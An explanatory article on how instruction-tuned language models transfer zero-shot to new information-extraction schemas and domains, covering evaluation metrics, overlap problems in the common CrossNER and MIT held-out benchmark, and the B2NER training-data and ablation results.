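# Zero-shot transfer of instruction-tuned language models to new extraction schemas and domains

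## What is an extraction schema, and what does it mean to follow a new one?

Information extraction turns plain text into structured records that fit a database. A program reads a news story, a medical abstract or a job advertisement and returns the people, drugs or skills that the text mentions, how they are connected, and what happened to them. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe an analyst who follows airline stocks and needs to know from every article about a fare increase which airline raised fares first, by how much, on what date, and which rivals followed.

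An extraction schema is a list, decided in advance, of what the program should look for. Many papers call it an ontology. Each entry is a type, or label, such as "airline" or "works for". *GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) defines a schema as the set of labels together with their definitions, although many systems receive only the labels. The domain is the subject and kind of text, such as newswire, biomedical abstracts or restaurant queries. The schema can change while the domain stays the same, and vice versa.

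For a long time, researchers built a new extractor for every schema. More recently they have trained language models on many extraction tasks at once, with the schema written into the prompt, and have reported that these models also work on schemas and domains absent from the training. This approach is attractive mostly because it could save money. Jurafsky and Martin write that labelling a large training set is extremely expensive and that extractors trained on one kind of text generalise poorly to another. Sainz and colleagues describe the usual remedy, annotating each new domain and schema from scratch, as unfeasible in cost and human effort.

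### Three tasks, one sentence, two schemas

Most of the literature concerns three tasks. The first is named entity recognition, which the other two build on. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a named entity as roughly anything that has a proper name, though in practice people also use the term for dates, prices and much else. The program has to find the span of text (where the entity begins and ends) and give it a type.

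Relation extraction finds pairs of related entities and names the relation. Order matters, because "Orbin employs Ruiz" and "Ruiz employs Orbin" are different claims. *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes easier and harder versions of the task. In the easiest, the program receives both entities and only has to name the relation. In the hardest, it must also find both entities' spans and assign each entity a type.

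Event extraction usually takes its vocabulary from the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005), which define an event as a specific occurrence involving participants. The event's trigger is the word that most clearly expresses the occurrence, often the main verb but sometimes a noun ("the attack") or an adjective ("bankrupt"). The event's arguments are its participants and attributes such as the time, and each argument fills a role, such as the buyer in a sale.

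Two customers might want to extract information from the invented sentence "Marta Ruiz resigned from Orbin in May, and she has since moved to Lyon," where Orbin is a company. The first customer's schema, A, covers persons, organisations and locations, and includes only proper names. The second customer's schema, B, also includes pronouns. It limits "location" to natural features such as mountains and rivers, and has a separate type, "geo-political entity", for cities and countries. The customers also want different relations and events.

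| Task | Correct answer under schema A | Correct answer under schema B |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Marta Ruiz: person<br>Orbin: organisation<br>Lyon: location | Marta Ruiz: person<br>Orbin: organisation<br>she: person<br>Lyon: geo-political entity |
| Relations | lives in (Marta Ruiz, Lyon) | has worked for (Marta Ruiz, Orbin) |
| Events | relocation<br>trigger: moved<br>person: Marta Ruiz<br>destination: Lyon | end of employment<br>trigger: resigned<br>person: Marta Ruiz<br>employer: Orbin<br>time: May |

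Which column is correct depends on the customer. If a program returned the left column to the second customer, every row would be wrong, even though the program had interpreted the sentence correctly.

### The same label with different meanings

The differences in the relation and event rows are easy to handle in principle, because the type names differ and a model can read them. The entity row is harder because both schemas have a type called "person" but differ on whether "she" counts as one.

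Two of the most heavily used datasets in the field disagree in this way. CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news text from a 2003 competition. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by the competition's organisers, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, defines named entities as phrases that contain names and divides them into persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous class for all remaining names. ACE 2005 also consists largely of news, but its annotators followed broader rules. Under the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Entities* (2006), they marked references to a person by name, occupation ("the butcher"), family relation ("dad") or pronoun ("he"), so ACE 2005 includes pronouns among its persons, unlike CoNLL-2003.

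The ACE rules are far more detailed than the word "person" suggests. Batman counts as a person because fictional humans are included, but Morris the cat does not. Titles are mentions in their own right, so "US Secretary of State Madeline Albright" contains four mentions of three entities: the woman (twice), the country and the department. CoNLL-2003 annotators usually marked only the outermost name when one name sat inside another. The survey *Techniques for Jointly Extracting Entities and Relations* (2021) points out that pronouns also make the task harder, because "its" may refer to a company in one sentence and a country in the next, and only the context settles which.

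In *Beyond Boundaries*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gathered 54 English and Chinese entity datasets and searched them systematically for such conflicts. In one experiment they took four datasets that all have a location label, trained a small model on one of them, and measured how well it found the locations in the other three. Scores were often low, but this could also come from differences in the texts. For more direct evidence, they searched for phrases that were annotated differently in different datasets. Some datasets, for example, separate places like "Times Square" from political entities like "Paris", while others label both as locations. Yang and colleagues had human experts split the conflicting labels into separately named types, including a new one for general mentions of a person such as "he" or "a hunter", which resulted in more than 400 types overall.

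One concept can also have several names, so a new name does not guarantee a new concept. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), a standardised collection of entity datasets in more than 50 languages, found six names for the organisation type, from "ORG" to "NEO". Renaming them all "ORG" is easy, but it leaves the underlying guidelines unchanged. Two datasets in the collection can still disagree about the span or type of similar mentions, so a shared name is weak evidence of a shared meaning.

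### A classifier with a fixed output layer

A traditional entity recogniser cannot attempt an unfamiliar schema because its tags are tied to the entity types it was built for. It gives every word one tag. "B" marks the first word of an entity, "I" marks any later word in it, and "O" marks a word outside any entity. Each type has its own B and I tags, so in schema A "Marta" gets B-person, "Ruiz" gets I-person and "resigned" gets O. With *n* types there are 2*n* + 1 tags, which makes nine for the four CoNLL-2003 types.

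The last layer of the network has one output for each of those tags. For each word, the network computes a vector of numbers, compares it with learned weights for each tag, and picks the tag with the highest score. The weights for "B-person" are learned from thousands of labelled persons. This network can't label programming languages because it has no output for them. Typing the words "programming language" somewhere has no effect, since the network identifies types only by output number. An engineer has to add two outputs, collect labelled examples and train again. Relation classifiers have the same limit. One built for TACRED, a common relation dataset, can only choose among 41 relations and "no relation". As late as August 2025, *Exploring Stability-Plasticity Trade-offs for Continual Named Entity Recognition* (2025) described most entity recognition models as working with a fixed set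 of predefined types.

### Instruction tuning puts the schema in the input

Instruction tuning removes this barrier by further training a language model on many tasks, each described in words in the prompt. *InstructUIE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential example in this field, converted 32 extraction datasets into one text format. Each training example has four parts: an instruction, a list of options, a text and an output.

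In that format, the invented sentence about Marta Ruiz becomes an example with four parts, the first three of which form the input. The instruction reads "Please list all entity words in the text that fit the category", followed by a note that the output should have the form "type1: word1; type2: word2". The options are the schema reduced to a list of names, here person, organisation and location. The text is the sentence itself. The fourth part is the output the model must learn to write, "person: Marta Ruiz; organisation: Orbin; location: Lyon". If nothing in the text fits any option, the right output is "None". For relations, the output pairs a relation name with its two entities, and for events it gives the event type and trigger, then each role with its span.

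In training, the model sees a large number of such pairs and adjusts its weights to make the correct output more probable. Xu and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

$$p(Y \mid X, P) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})$$

where *X* is the text, *P* is the prompt (instruction and options), and *Y* is the correct output, made up of *m* tokens, or word pieces. The model predicts each token *y<sub>i</sub>* from the text, the prompt and the tokens before it. The important thing about the formula is where the schema sits. It is in *P*, on the input side. The output is ordinary text, so a model that has never met the option "programming language" can still write those words and put "Python" after them. Nobody has to add an output or change a weight.

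The labels are now part of the model's input, so their wording matters. Wang, Zhou and colleagues rewrote cryptic labels, turning "people person place_of_birth" into "place of birth", and gave labels with the same meaning in different datasets a single name. Others put more than label names in the prompt. For example, Sainz and colleagues write the schema as Python code, with one class per type, a written definition inside the class and a few sample entities in a comment.

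A model can take its schema from the input without generating text. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) presents a tagger that turns a written definition of each type into a vector and compares words against those vectors, so a user can add a type by writing a definition. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents CALON, an extractor that reads the type names and descriptions next to the text and scores every candidate span against them. The older classifiers were limited by their fixed list of outputs rather than by classification itself.

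Accepting a new schema is much easier than following it. Any instruction-tuned model will accept a new schema and print something in the right format, but Wang, Xiao and colleagues observe that, across the field, support for user-specified types does not by itself produce accurate extraction on a new dataset. A model can fall short in at least two ways. First, the schema may leave out something the model needs to know. The label "person" doesn't specify whether pronouns count, so a model trained on data that labels only names is likely to skip "she". Second, the model may pay little attention to the labels. Yang and colleagues found that because all examples from one dataset share the same list of labels, models memorise the list instead of working out what the labels mean. They therefore varied the number and order of the types from one training prompt to the next.

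### Precision, recall and micro-F1

To measure how well a model follows a schema, researchers compare its output with the gold annotations, meaning the answers that human annotators gave under that schema. Precision is the share of the model's predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of the gold items that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

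The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot get a good score by predicting almost nothing or almost everything.

Under the standard scoring rule, an entity is correct only if its boundaries and type both match the gold annotation exactly. For a relation, both entity spans and the relation must match. An event trigger must be the right word with the right event type, and an argument must have the right role in the right type of event. Some evaluations relax the rule and accept partial overlap. Under exact matching, a near miss such as returning "Marta" for the gold span "Marta Ruiz" counts as two errors, one false prediction and one missed entity.

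Under schema B, the invented sentence has four gold entities: "Marta Ruiz", "Orbin", "she" and "Lyon". Suppose a model makes five predictions. It gets the first three entities right, but wrongly labels "Lyon" a location and "May" a person. Three of its five predictions are correct, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60. It labels three of the four gold entities correctly, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. Papers often multiply F1 by 100 and report this as 66.7.

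Micro-F1 pools the counts for all items in the test set, whatever their type, so frequent types dominate the score. The English test set of CoNLL-2003 contains 5,648 entities, of which 702 are miscellaneous names. A system that missed every miscellaneous name but made no other mistake would have a precision of 1, a recall of 4,946/5,648, and a micro-F1 of 0.93, well above the 0.89 of the best system in the original competition. Averaging the F1 of the four types would instead give 0.75. A system can therefore get a respectable micro-F1 while failing completely on one type, which is a problem when testing whether a model can handle types that are new to it.

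Exact matching also means that an answer can lose points under a new schema even though the model's interpretation of the sentence hasn't changed. The answer that was perfect under schema A (Marta Ruiz as person, Orbin as organisation, Lyon as location) gets two of its three predictions right under schema B and misses two of the four gold entities, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.57. To score 1 again, the model would have to add "she" and relabel Lyon. In a zero-shot test, it gets no labelled examples from the new dataset, so it would have to make these changes using only the prompt and what it had learned before.

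## What counts as unseen, and how is a held-out test built?

A model that never trained on the test dataset's labelled examples may still have trained on text from the same website, on other datasets with a "person" type, or on a type with a different name and nearly the same meaning. Researchers use "zero-shot" and "unseen" for all of these situations, so two zero-shot scores can measure quite different things.

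### Six things a test can hold out

The builder of a test can keep any of the following out of the training data:

1. The individual texts. The model trains on some sentences and faces others, but both sets can come from one dataset and use the same types.
2. The dataset. Training includes no example from the test dataset, though it may include other datasets with similar texts or types.
3. The domain. A model trained on news stories has to handle restaurant queries, for instance.
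4. The type names. No training schema contains the word "algorithm".
5. The type meanings. No training type covers the same things under any name.
6. The annotation rules. The test annotators settled border cases, such as pronouns or the exact end of a span, in ways that no training dataset shares.

Holding out one of these does not automatically hold out the next. Let *A* be the collection of training datasets and *B* the collection of test datasets, and let *S<sub>d</sub>* be the set of type names in the schema of dataset *d*. The type names in training and test are then

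$$S_A = \bigcup_{d \in A} S_d, \qquad S_B = \bigcup_{d \in B} S_d$$

The training and test datasets are disjoint if *A* ∩ *B* = ∅, and their type names are disjoint if *S<sub>A</sub>* ∩ *S<sub>B</sub>* = ∅. Disjoint datasets can still share type names. Suppose *A* contains only CoNLL-2003, and *B* contains only CrossNER AI, a set of annotated Wikipedia sentences about artificial intelligence. The two datasets have no examples in common, but CrossNER AI has all four CoNLL-2003 types, so *S<sub>A</sub>* ∩ *S<sub>B</sub>* has four members. The unseen names are those in *S<sub>B</sub>* but not in *S<sub>A</sub>*. Adding training datasets can shrink this set but not enlarge it, so a model tuned on more datasets usually faces a less novel test.

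Let *m<sub>d</sub>(t)* be the set of all spans, in any text, that the annotators of dataset *d* would mark as type *t*. Two types have the same meaning if these sets are equal, even if their names differ. The name "location" has different meanings in different datasets. CoNLL-2003 counts countries and cities as locations, while OntoNotes, a large corpus with 18 types, puts them under "geo-political entity" and keeps "location" for things like mountain ranges and bodies of water. Yang and colleagues tested transfer between the two datasets in both directions, and "location" was a seen type by name each time. The model trained on CoNLL-2003 found 65% of the OntoNotes locations, but fewer than 5% of its predictions were correct. The model trained on OntoNotes found only 1.2% of the CoNLL-2003 locations.

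### The first tests held out types

The first test of zero-shot entity recognition held out entity types but took its training and test texts from the same source. Aly, Vlachos and McDonald (2021), in *Leveraging Type Descriptions for Zero-shot Named Entity Recognition and Classification*, present their work as the first on the task. They ranked the OntoNotes types by frequency and trained on the four most common (person, geo-political entity, organisation and date). They assigned the remaining types alternately to a development set, used to tune the system, and a test set. They split MedMentions, a biomedical dataset, in the same way, with 11 types for training, five for development and five for testing.

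Aly and colleagues took four rules from a 2018 study of zero-shot learning by Xian and others. A test should use the rarer types, because people probably already have labelled data for the common ones. It should average the scores of the types, so that a frequent type cannot dominate. Researchers should tune their settings on types that occur in neither training nor test. The underlying network may be pretrained on any amount of text, as long as that text does not include the test samples. To check this last point, Aly and colleagues compared their development and test data with the Wikipedia part of their network's pretraining text. They also excluded seven OntoNotes types, such as percentages, that a simple rule-based program could recognise. This left three test types (locations, works of art and facilities) with 480 mentions in total. Their best system reached an average F1 of 0.45 on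 these when scored word by word, and 0.25 when scored on whole spans.

Since training and test sentences come from the same source, a difference in domain can't explain a low score. The test therefore isolates transfer to new types better than most later designs, but it doesn't measure transfer to new domains. All the types come from one set of guidelines, so a model can learn some of the annotators' habits from the training types.

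Aly and colleagues hid the test types by deleting their annotations from the training sentences, which probably also made the test harder. "Huaqiao Park" is a facility, but in training the model learns that it is not an entity. At test time, the model has to recognise "Shantou Harbour" as a facility. It could do badly because of this training, even if it interprets the description of the new type correctly.

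### How seven datasets became the usual test

Instruction-tuned extractors train on many datasets at once, so it is much easier to leave out whole datasets than to find and remove a type from all of them. Wang and colleagues left out whole datasets for entities in *InstructUIE*, training on 18 and testing on seven others: the five domains of CrossNER, plus MIT Movie and MIT Restaurant. For relations, they held out randomly chosen labels. Earlier that year, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Information Extraction as Unified Semantic Matching*, had used the two MIT datasets among nine for zero-shot tests of their model, USM. Wang and colleagues used USM as their baseline on the seven datasets. Sainz and colleagues then reported scores on the same seven, and Yang and colleagues explicitly adopted the set from *InstructUIE*.

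Researchers disagreed from the start about what data the models had been trained on. Wang and colleagues write that USM was trained on the same corpora it was tested on, with only the test labels held out. But according to Lou and colleagues, the only hand-annotated extraction dataset in USM's pretraining was OntoNotes. The rest was question-answering data and relation data produced by aligning text with knowledge bases.

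Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) built *CrossNER*, which makes up most of the test, for a different purpose. They wanted to study how a recogniser trained on CoNLL-2003 news adapts to a specialised field with only 100 or 200 labelled sentences. They complained that existing target datasets were too close to news, covered no particular subject, or had only general types such as person and location. They sampled Wikipedia sentences on five subjects and labelled them automatically with DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. Two annotators and an expert then corrected the labels. Because the recogniser starts from CoNLL-2003, each of the five schemas deliberately keeps the four CoNLL-2003 types and adds specialised ones such as "enzyme" or "political party".

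The two MIT datasets consist of short queries such as "any restaurants open right now", although Wang and colleagues call them "Movie Review" and "Restaurant Review". The table gives Yang and colleagues' counts of test sentences and types. The last column shows how many types Sainz and colleagues class as seen for their model GoLLIE, which they trained on nine datasets that they label as news or biomedical.

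| Dataset | Kind of text | Test sentences | Types | Seen types for GoLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNER politics | Wikipedia | 650 | 9 | 7 |
| CrossNER science | Wikipedia | 543 | 17 | 8 |
| CrossNER music | Wikipedia | 465 | 13 | 6 |
| CrossNER AI | Wikipedia | 431 | 14 | 6 |
| CrossNER literature | Wikipedia | 416 | 12 | 6 |
| MIT Movie | queries | 2,441 | 12 | 1 |
| MIT Restaurant | queries | 1,520 | 8 | 3 |
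| Total | | 6,466 | 85 | 37 |

A model whose training data covers only two broad domains has already seen 37 of the 85 types, or 44%. The 85 also include duplicates. The five CrossNER schemas have 65 entries but only 39 different names, because person, organisation, location, country and miscellaneous occur in all five.

Papers such as the one by Yang and colleagues report the unweighted average of the seven scores. CrossNER supplies 39% of the sentences but five of the seven scores, so its datasets, which have the most familiar types, influence the average most. The column of seen types does not show how much of a score comes from those types, because common types such as "person" dominate micro-F1.

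### Testing the claim of no overlap

Wang and colleagues write that in their setting the training and testing tasks "do not overlap at all". This is correct for the datasets, because they removed all seven from training.

It is wrong for type names. Their benchmark contains 19 entity datasets besides the seven in the test, and training used 18, so at most one of the 19 was left out. Several of the 19, including CoNLL-2003, WikiNEuRal and MultiNERD, label persons, organisations and locations, which are types in every CrossNER schema. Wang and colleagues also merge label names, so types that overlap in meaning can end up with the same name.

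Some types overlap in meaning without sharing a name. MultiNERD has a "media" type that, in the summary by Sainz and colleagues, covers the titles of films, books, songs and albums as well as fictional characters. In the seven-dataset test, a model has to find books in CrossNER literature, songs and albums in CrossNER music, and titles and characters in MIT Movie. MultiNERD's "celestial body" also overlaps with "astronomical object" in CrossNER science. Training on MultiNERD therefore covers all of these entities, although it does not teach a model to distinguish songs from albums.

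The CrossNER domains are only partly new. Liu and colleagues found little overlap between the most frequent words in CoNLL-2003 and those in their five domains, so CrossNER differs a lot from news. But Yang and colleagues list four of the training datasets (MultiNERD, Polyglot-NER, WikiANN and WikiNEuRal) as Wikipedia text, which is also the source of every CrossNER sentence. A model tuned on these has learned Wikipedia's style and how its articles introduce people and places. Removing CrossNER from training also does not guarantee that its sentences are absent from the other four datasets.

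A good average score on the seven-dataset test can therefore show that a model handles a new dataset with a new mixture of familiar and unfamiliar types, but not that it handles types absent from its training data.

### The CrossNER AI schema, type by type

Sainz and colleagues went through each test schema and sorted its types. In CrossNER AI they class six types as seen: person, organisation, location, country, product and miscellaneous. The other eight are unseen: algorithm, task, field, metric, researcher, university, conference and programming language. (The original table by Liu and colleagues omits the last two, as does its copy in *Retrieval-Enhanced Named Entity Recognition* (2024).)

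Sainz and colleagues list "country" as a seen type for GoLLIE, although no training dataset uses that name. They chose to be strict because the training data includes a similar label, "geo-political entity". The model has trained on many sentences in which a country was a correct answer, so only the name and the exclusion of cities and other places are new. Researchers who compared only the names would count this as transfer to a new type.

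Consider the invented sentence "At NeurIPS in Canada, Ana Okoro of Ghent University presented a Python version of the perceptron." It contains six entities under the CrossNER AI schema:

| Entity | Correct type | Class for GoLLIE | Closest familiar type |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | conference | unseen | event |
| Canada | country | seen | geo-political entity |
| Ana Okoro | researcher | unseen | person |
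| Ghent University | university | unseen | organisation |
| Python | programming language | unseen | perhaps product |
| perceptron | algorithm | unseen | none |

Five of the six types are unseen, but they are not equally new. A model can label Ana Okoro correctly by finding a person's name, which it has done thousands of times, and then choosing the narrower of two types. "Perceptron" is harder because news and biomedical schemas have no type that resembles an algorithm. If a model ignores the new schema and returns Canada as a location, Ana Okoro as a person and Ghent University as an organisation, its F1 is 0 because all three types are wrong, even though all three spans are exact.

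Whether an entity type counts as unseen is a matter of judgement, and a different reasonable choice would change the number of unseen types. Sainz and colleagues class "country" as seen but "university" and "researcher" as unseen, although universities are organisations and researchers are people, just as countries are geo-political entities. The difference may be that countries make up a large share of geo-political entities, while universities make up a small share of organisations.

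Some of the seen types are also less familiar than they look. In the politics domain, Liu and colleagues label politicians "politician" and use "person" only for everyone else. They mention similar pairs in other domains, such as scientist and person. A model that labels every politician a person would do well on CoNLL-2003 and badly on the CrossNER politics data. "Miscellaneous" changes even more, because it covers names that don't fit the other types, and CoNLL-2003 has three other types while CrossNER AI has thirteen. *PromptNER* (2023) points out that the CrossNER domains also differ in what they treat as an entity. For example, "deep learning" is an entity in the AI data, but "polling" is not one in the politics data. Sainz and colleagues sometimes found lower scores on seen types than on unseen ones, which they attribute to types whose guidelines had changed a great deal.

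### Separating new domains from new types

The seven-dataset test usually changes the domain and the types together, so it's unclear which change caused a low score. *SLIMER-IT* (Zamai, Rigutini and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-tier test for Italian. All models train on news text with three types: person, organisation and location. The in-domain tier tests the same types on more news. The out-of-domain tier tests them on fiction and on the writings and speeches of the politician Alcide De Gasperi. The third tier tests unseen types, using the Italian part of MultiNERD. Zamai and colleagues removed the three trained types and another with only four instances, which left 11 types such as "animal", "food" and "celestial body".

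GNER, a method in which the model copies out the text with a tag on every word, scored 90.3 on news, 88.9 on fiction and 82.5 on the De Gasperi texts, but only 1.2 on the unseen types. SLIMER-IT, which uses the same underlying language model but asks for one type at a time and supplies a definition, scored 85.8, 82.5 and 81.7 on the same texts and 54.7 on the unseen types. GNER could extract almost nothing beyond the three types it had trained on, yet a test with only the first two tiers would have ranked it slightly ahead of SLIMER-IT.

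Zamai and colleagues also tested three existing models trained on synthetic data with a huge number of types, and marked their results on the third tier "all seen". These models scored only 12.8 to 17.4 there, so training on a type doesn't guarantee a good score, at least when the training data is synthetic.

This design gives good evidence that transfer to new domains and transfer to new types are separate abilities, but the size of the gap may be specific to the set-up. Training on only three types puts little pressure on a model to use the type names, and a model trained on hundreds may behave differently. The third tier may also involve a change of domain. Zamai and colleagues describe MultiNERD as news, like their training data, but Sainz and colleagues list it as Wikipedia, as do Yang and colleagues.

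### Stricter rules for choosing the test datasets

Another option is to hold out whole datasets but choose them more carefully. *MR-UIE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict zero-shot protocol in which the test datasets share neither domain nor schema with the training data. If a test met this condition, a good score would be strong evidence of transfer, because the model could not rely on familiar texts or types.

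Li and colleagues' own datasets do not meet this standard. They train on CoNLL-2003 and test on the politics and music parts of CrossNER, which contain all four CoNLL-2003 types. Their training and test data each include a dataset of financial events. They list social media among the domains the model never saw in training, but they train on MIT Restaurant, which their table labels as social media. Whether a dataset is held out also depends on the model. MIT Restaurant is test data for Wang and colleagues but training data for Li and colleagues, so a reader has to check each model's training list.

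Yang and colleagues make a more modest distinction within the seven-dataset test. They mark the datasets in which, by their count, every type is unseen, and call this the stricter zero-shot evaluation. These are MIT Movie and MIT Restaurant in English, and a legal and a mathematical dataset in a parallel Chinese test. The five CrossNER domains form a second group, with a mixture of common and unseen types. This takes no extra work and prevents a strong average on CrossNER from hiding a weak result on new types. But the marks apply to whole datasets, so unlike Sainz and colleagues' lists, they do not separate "person" from "algorithm" within CrossNER AI. The all-unseen datasets in English are also the only ones made of queries, so new types again coincide with a new kind of text.

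The two groups also disagree about which types are new. Sainz and colleagues class "year" in MIT Movie and "location", "price" and "hours" in MIT Restaurant as seen. Yang and colleagues count all four as unseen, even though their training data includes OntoNotes, which has types for dates, times, money and locations. This is probably because they judge a type by its meaning rather than its name. Before the test, they rewrote the labels to match what the annotators had marked, and their list of types includes "proximity or location description", "price description" and "operating hours". In a restaurant query, a location can be a word like "nearby", whereas OntoNotes uses the type for places such as mountain ranges, so the meaning is mostly new even though the name is familiar.

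None of these designs tests annotation rules separately, though every held-out dataset has its own. For example, MIT Restaurant labels the whole phrase "open right now" in "any restaurants open right now" as operating hours. A model can't tell from the label alone where the span should begin or whether such a phrase counts at all. Yang and colleagues examined their best model's errors on this dataset and found reasonable predictions that broke conventions of this kind. They consider these conventions hard to describe in writing and hard for a model to learn without training on the dataset. In 2024 they were already concerned that models might soon approach the highest score achievable on such held-out tests.

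## How well do models trained on human-annotated datasets transfer?

Wang and colleagues report that InstructUIE's F1 on MIT Restaurant was 82.6 when its training data included the dataset and 21.0 when it didn't. On MIT Movie, the scores were 89.0 and 63.0. BERT-base, a far smaller model, scored 81.0 on MIT Restaurant and 88.8 on MIT Movie after training on each dataset. So training on many other datasets adds very little when labelled examples from the target dataset are available. Without those examples, the model has to rely on its training on other datasets, which helped very little with restaurant queries.

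The gap also appears on other datasets. *DiZiNER* (2026) lists scores on 13 datasets for UniversalNER, a model tuned on entity annotations by ChatGPT. UniversalNER averaged 46.5 on datasets absent from its training and 86.6 after training on them.

### What the gap mixes together

A model that wasn't trained on MIT Restaurant faces at least three problems when tested on it. The text consists of short queries, while most training datasets consist of edited prose. Most of the entity types, such as "amenity", are also missing from the training data. Finally, the model has no information about the annotators' habits, such as where they ended a span. One F1 score can't show how much each problem contributed, but a few comparisons give a rough indication.

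In *IEPILE*, Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested transfer to datasets that closely resembled the training data. They trained a model on data that included ACE 2005 and a Chinese news dataset, then tested it on ACE 2004 and People Daily, which have similar schemas. It scored 77.0 on ACE 2004 and 95.3 on People Daily, compared with 84.3 and 98.3 when they fine-tuned the same base model directly on each dataset. Leaving a dataset out of training therefore lowered the score by only about seven points on ACE 2004 and three on People Daily when the training data included a similar dataset.

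UniversalNER scored only 27.8 on OntoNotes without training on it, even though much of the dataset's text is of familiar kinds and many of its types, such as person, organisation and date, are common. With training, it scored 89.9, a gap as large as InstructUIE's on MIT Restaurant. On CoNLL-2003, which has only four broad types, the scores were 72.2 and 93.3. Different definitions and annotation habits probably explain much of the OntoNotes gap, although its 18 types also give a model more chances to confuse one with another.

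*Just Pass Twice* has the most direct evidence on annotation habits. When "location" was defined as a geographical place, its tagger missed much of what the annotators of MIT Restaurant had marked. A definition that also covered words like "nearby" and "east" raised F1 for that type by 32.6 points. Defining "price" to include words like "cheap" as well as sums of money raised its F1 by 34.9 points. The queries and type names stayed the same, so the gains came from definitions that better matched what the annotators had marked. Some habits are harder to put into a definition. In one query, the annotators marked "within a mile" as the location, but the model returned "a mile of here", which counts as an error under exact matching.

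### Training datasets that contradict each other

Training on datasets that label the same entity differently also causes problems. "Belgium" is a location in CoNLL-2003 but a geo-political entity in OntoNotes. If the prompt lists only label names, a model tuned on both datasets does best by identifying the dataset from the list and applying that dataset's rules. This works well on the training datasets but fails on a new one.

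*Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER* (2025) describes the same problem within a single specialist field. Some cybersecurity datasets label only names while others include generic phrases, so the same word can be labeled as an entity in one part of the merged data and not in another. The original paper had not explained the scope of one label, which became clear only from a trained model's predictions.

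Researchers have handled conflicting label definitions by dropping datasets, merging labels or rewriting them. Gui and colleagues found that their early training runs were unstable because datasets defined the same types differently. Of their four datasets with labels for people and organisations, they kept only CoNLL-2003 and dropped WikiANN, WikiNEuRal and Polyglot-NER. *ESNERA* (2025) automates the decision about which labels to merge by measuring how many entities two labels share across datasets and how similar they are in meaning. Yang and colleagues kept nearly all their datasets and rewrote the labels, mostly by hand.

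### How B2NER's training data was made

Yang and colleagues call their models B2NER. They prepared the training data in three steps and then changed how the prompts present it.

They first looked for conflicts by running their cross-dataset test on every pair of datasets with a similar type and treating a low F1 as a possible conflict. For the location label, F1 between CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes was 8.7 in one direction and 2.4 in the other. A rule-based program then found the phrases that the two datasets annotate differently and sorted them by whether the second dataset gave the phrase another type, left it out, or marked only part of it.

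Next, four students with annotation experience split and renamed the types, using the list of conflicts, sample annotations and the most frequent entities of each type. One subtle conflict occurs when a dataset has both a broad type and a narrow one. If a schema contains "person" and "writer", "person" means everyone except writers, so the students renamed it "person->others". Because they renamed types and left individual sentences unchanged, the whole taxonomy of more than 400 types took only about 80 hours.

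The third step was pruning. The 40 training datasets contained about 1.42 million samples, most of them full of common types. Polyglot-NER alone supplied 47% of the English samples and has only three types: person, location and organisation. For each type *t* in each dataset, Yang and colleagues filled a pool *S<sub>t</sub>* with up to 400 samples. While the pool had room, a new sample *x* entered it with probability

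$$p = 1 - \max_{y \in S_t} \cos(x, y)$$

where the cosine measures how similar two texts are in meaning. If the closest sample already in the pool has a similarity of 0.9 to the new one, the new one has a 10% chance of entering. The result was a set of 51,907 samples, less than 4% of the original data, with roughly equal numbers in English and Chinese. None of Polyglot-NER's samples remained.

Finally, Yang and colleagues varied the list of labels from prompt to prompt, so that a model could not use the list to identify the dataset. They kept the types that occur in the text so that the answer remained correct, except in some samples, where they removed a type from both the prompt and the answer. In those samples, the model has to leave out entities it would normally extract, and the only clue is that their label is missing from the prompt.

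Yang and colleagues also trained their main models on Pile-NER, the ChatGPT-annotated data used to train UniversalNER, to allow comparison with earlier work. These models therefore did not learn from human annotations alone, but leaving out Pile-NER lowered the English average by only 0.3 points.

### Held-out results and ablations

In 2024, the 7-billion-parameter version of B2NER averaged 69.8 on the seven-dataset test, and the 20-billion-parameter version averaged 72.1. A baseline with the same base model and data sources, but none of the changes described above, averaged 50.3. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 60.1.

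The gap between trained-on and held-out scores also shrank. B2NER-7B scored 56.8 on MIT Restaurant when the dataset was held out, and a version trained on it scored 83.7. This 27-point gap is less than half of InstructUIE's 62. On MIT Movie, the scores were 70.2 and 90.8, a gap of 21 points, which is only slightly smaller than InstructUIE's 26.

Yang and colleagues also removed their changes one at a time:

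| Model | English average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| B2NER-7B | 69.8 | 60.3 |
| without the shared taxonomy | 62.4 | 58.5 |
| with dataset names in the prompt instead of the taxonomy | 60.5 | 57.0 |
| without pruning | 66.2 | 56.6 |
| without the varied label lists | 68.5 | 59.7 |
| without any of these changes (baseline) | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| without Pile-NER | 69.5 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4 | 60.1 | 55.5 |
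| GPT-4 with the original label names | 53.0 | 50.6 |

In English, the taxonomy matters most. Adding dataset names to prompts produced a lower average than using no remedy, which supports the explanation that models learn separate rules for each dataset. The name "CoNLL-2003" resolves the contradiction about Belgium during training, but the model has never seen the name of a held-out dataset. Removing the taxonomy, pruning and varied lists one at a time lowers the English results by amounts that add up to 12.3 points, while removing all three together lowers them by 19.5. Each change therefore seems to make up for part of the loss when another is missing.

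In experiments on Chinese data, Yang and colleagues found that scores peaked at a moderate number of training samples, whichever sampling method they used.

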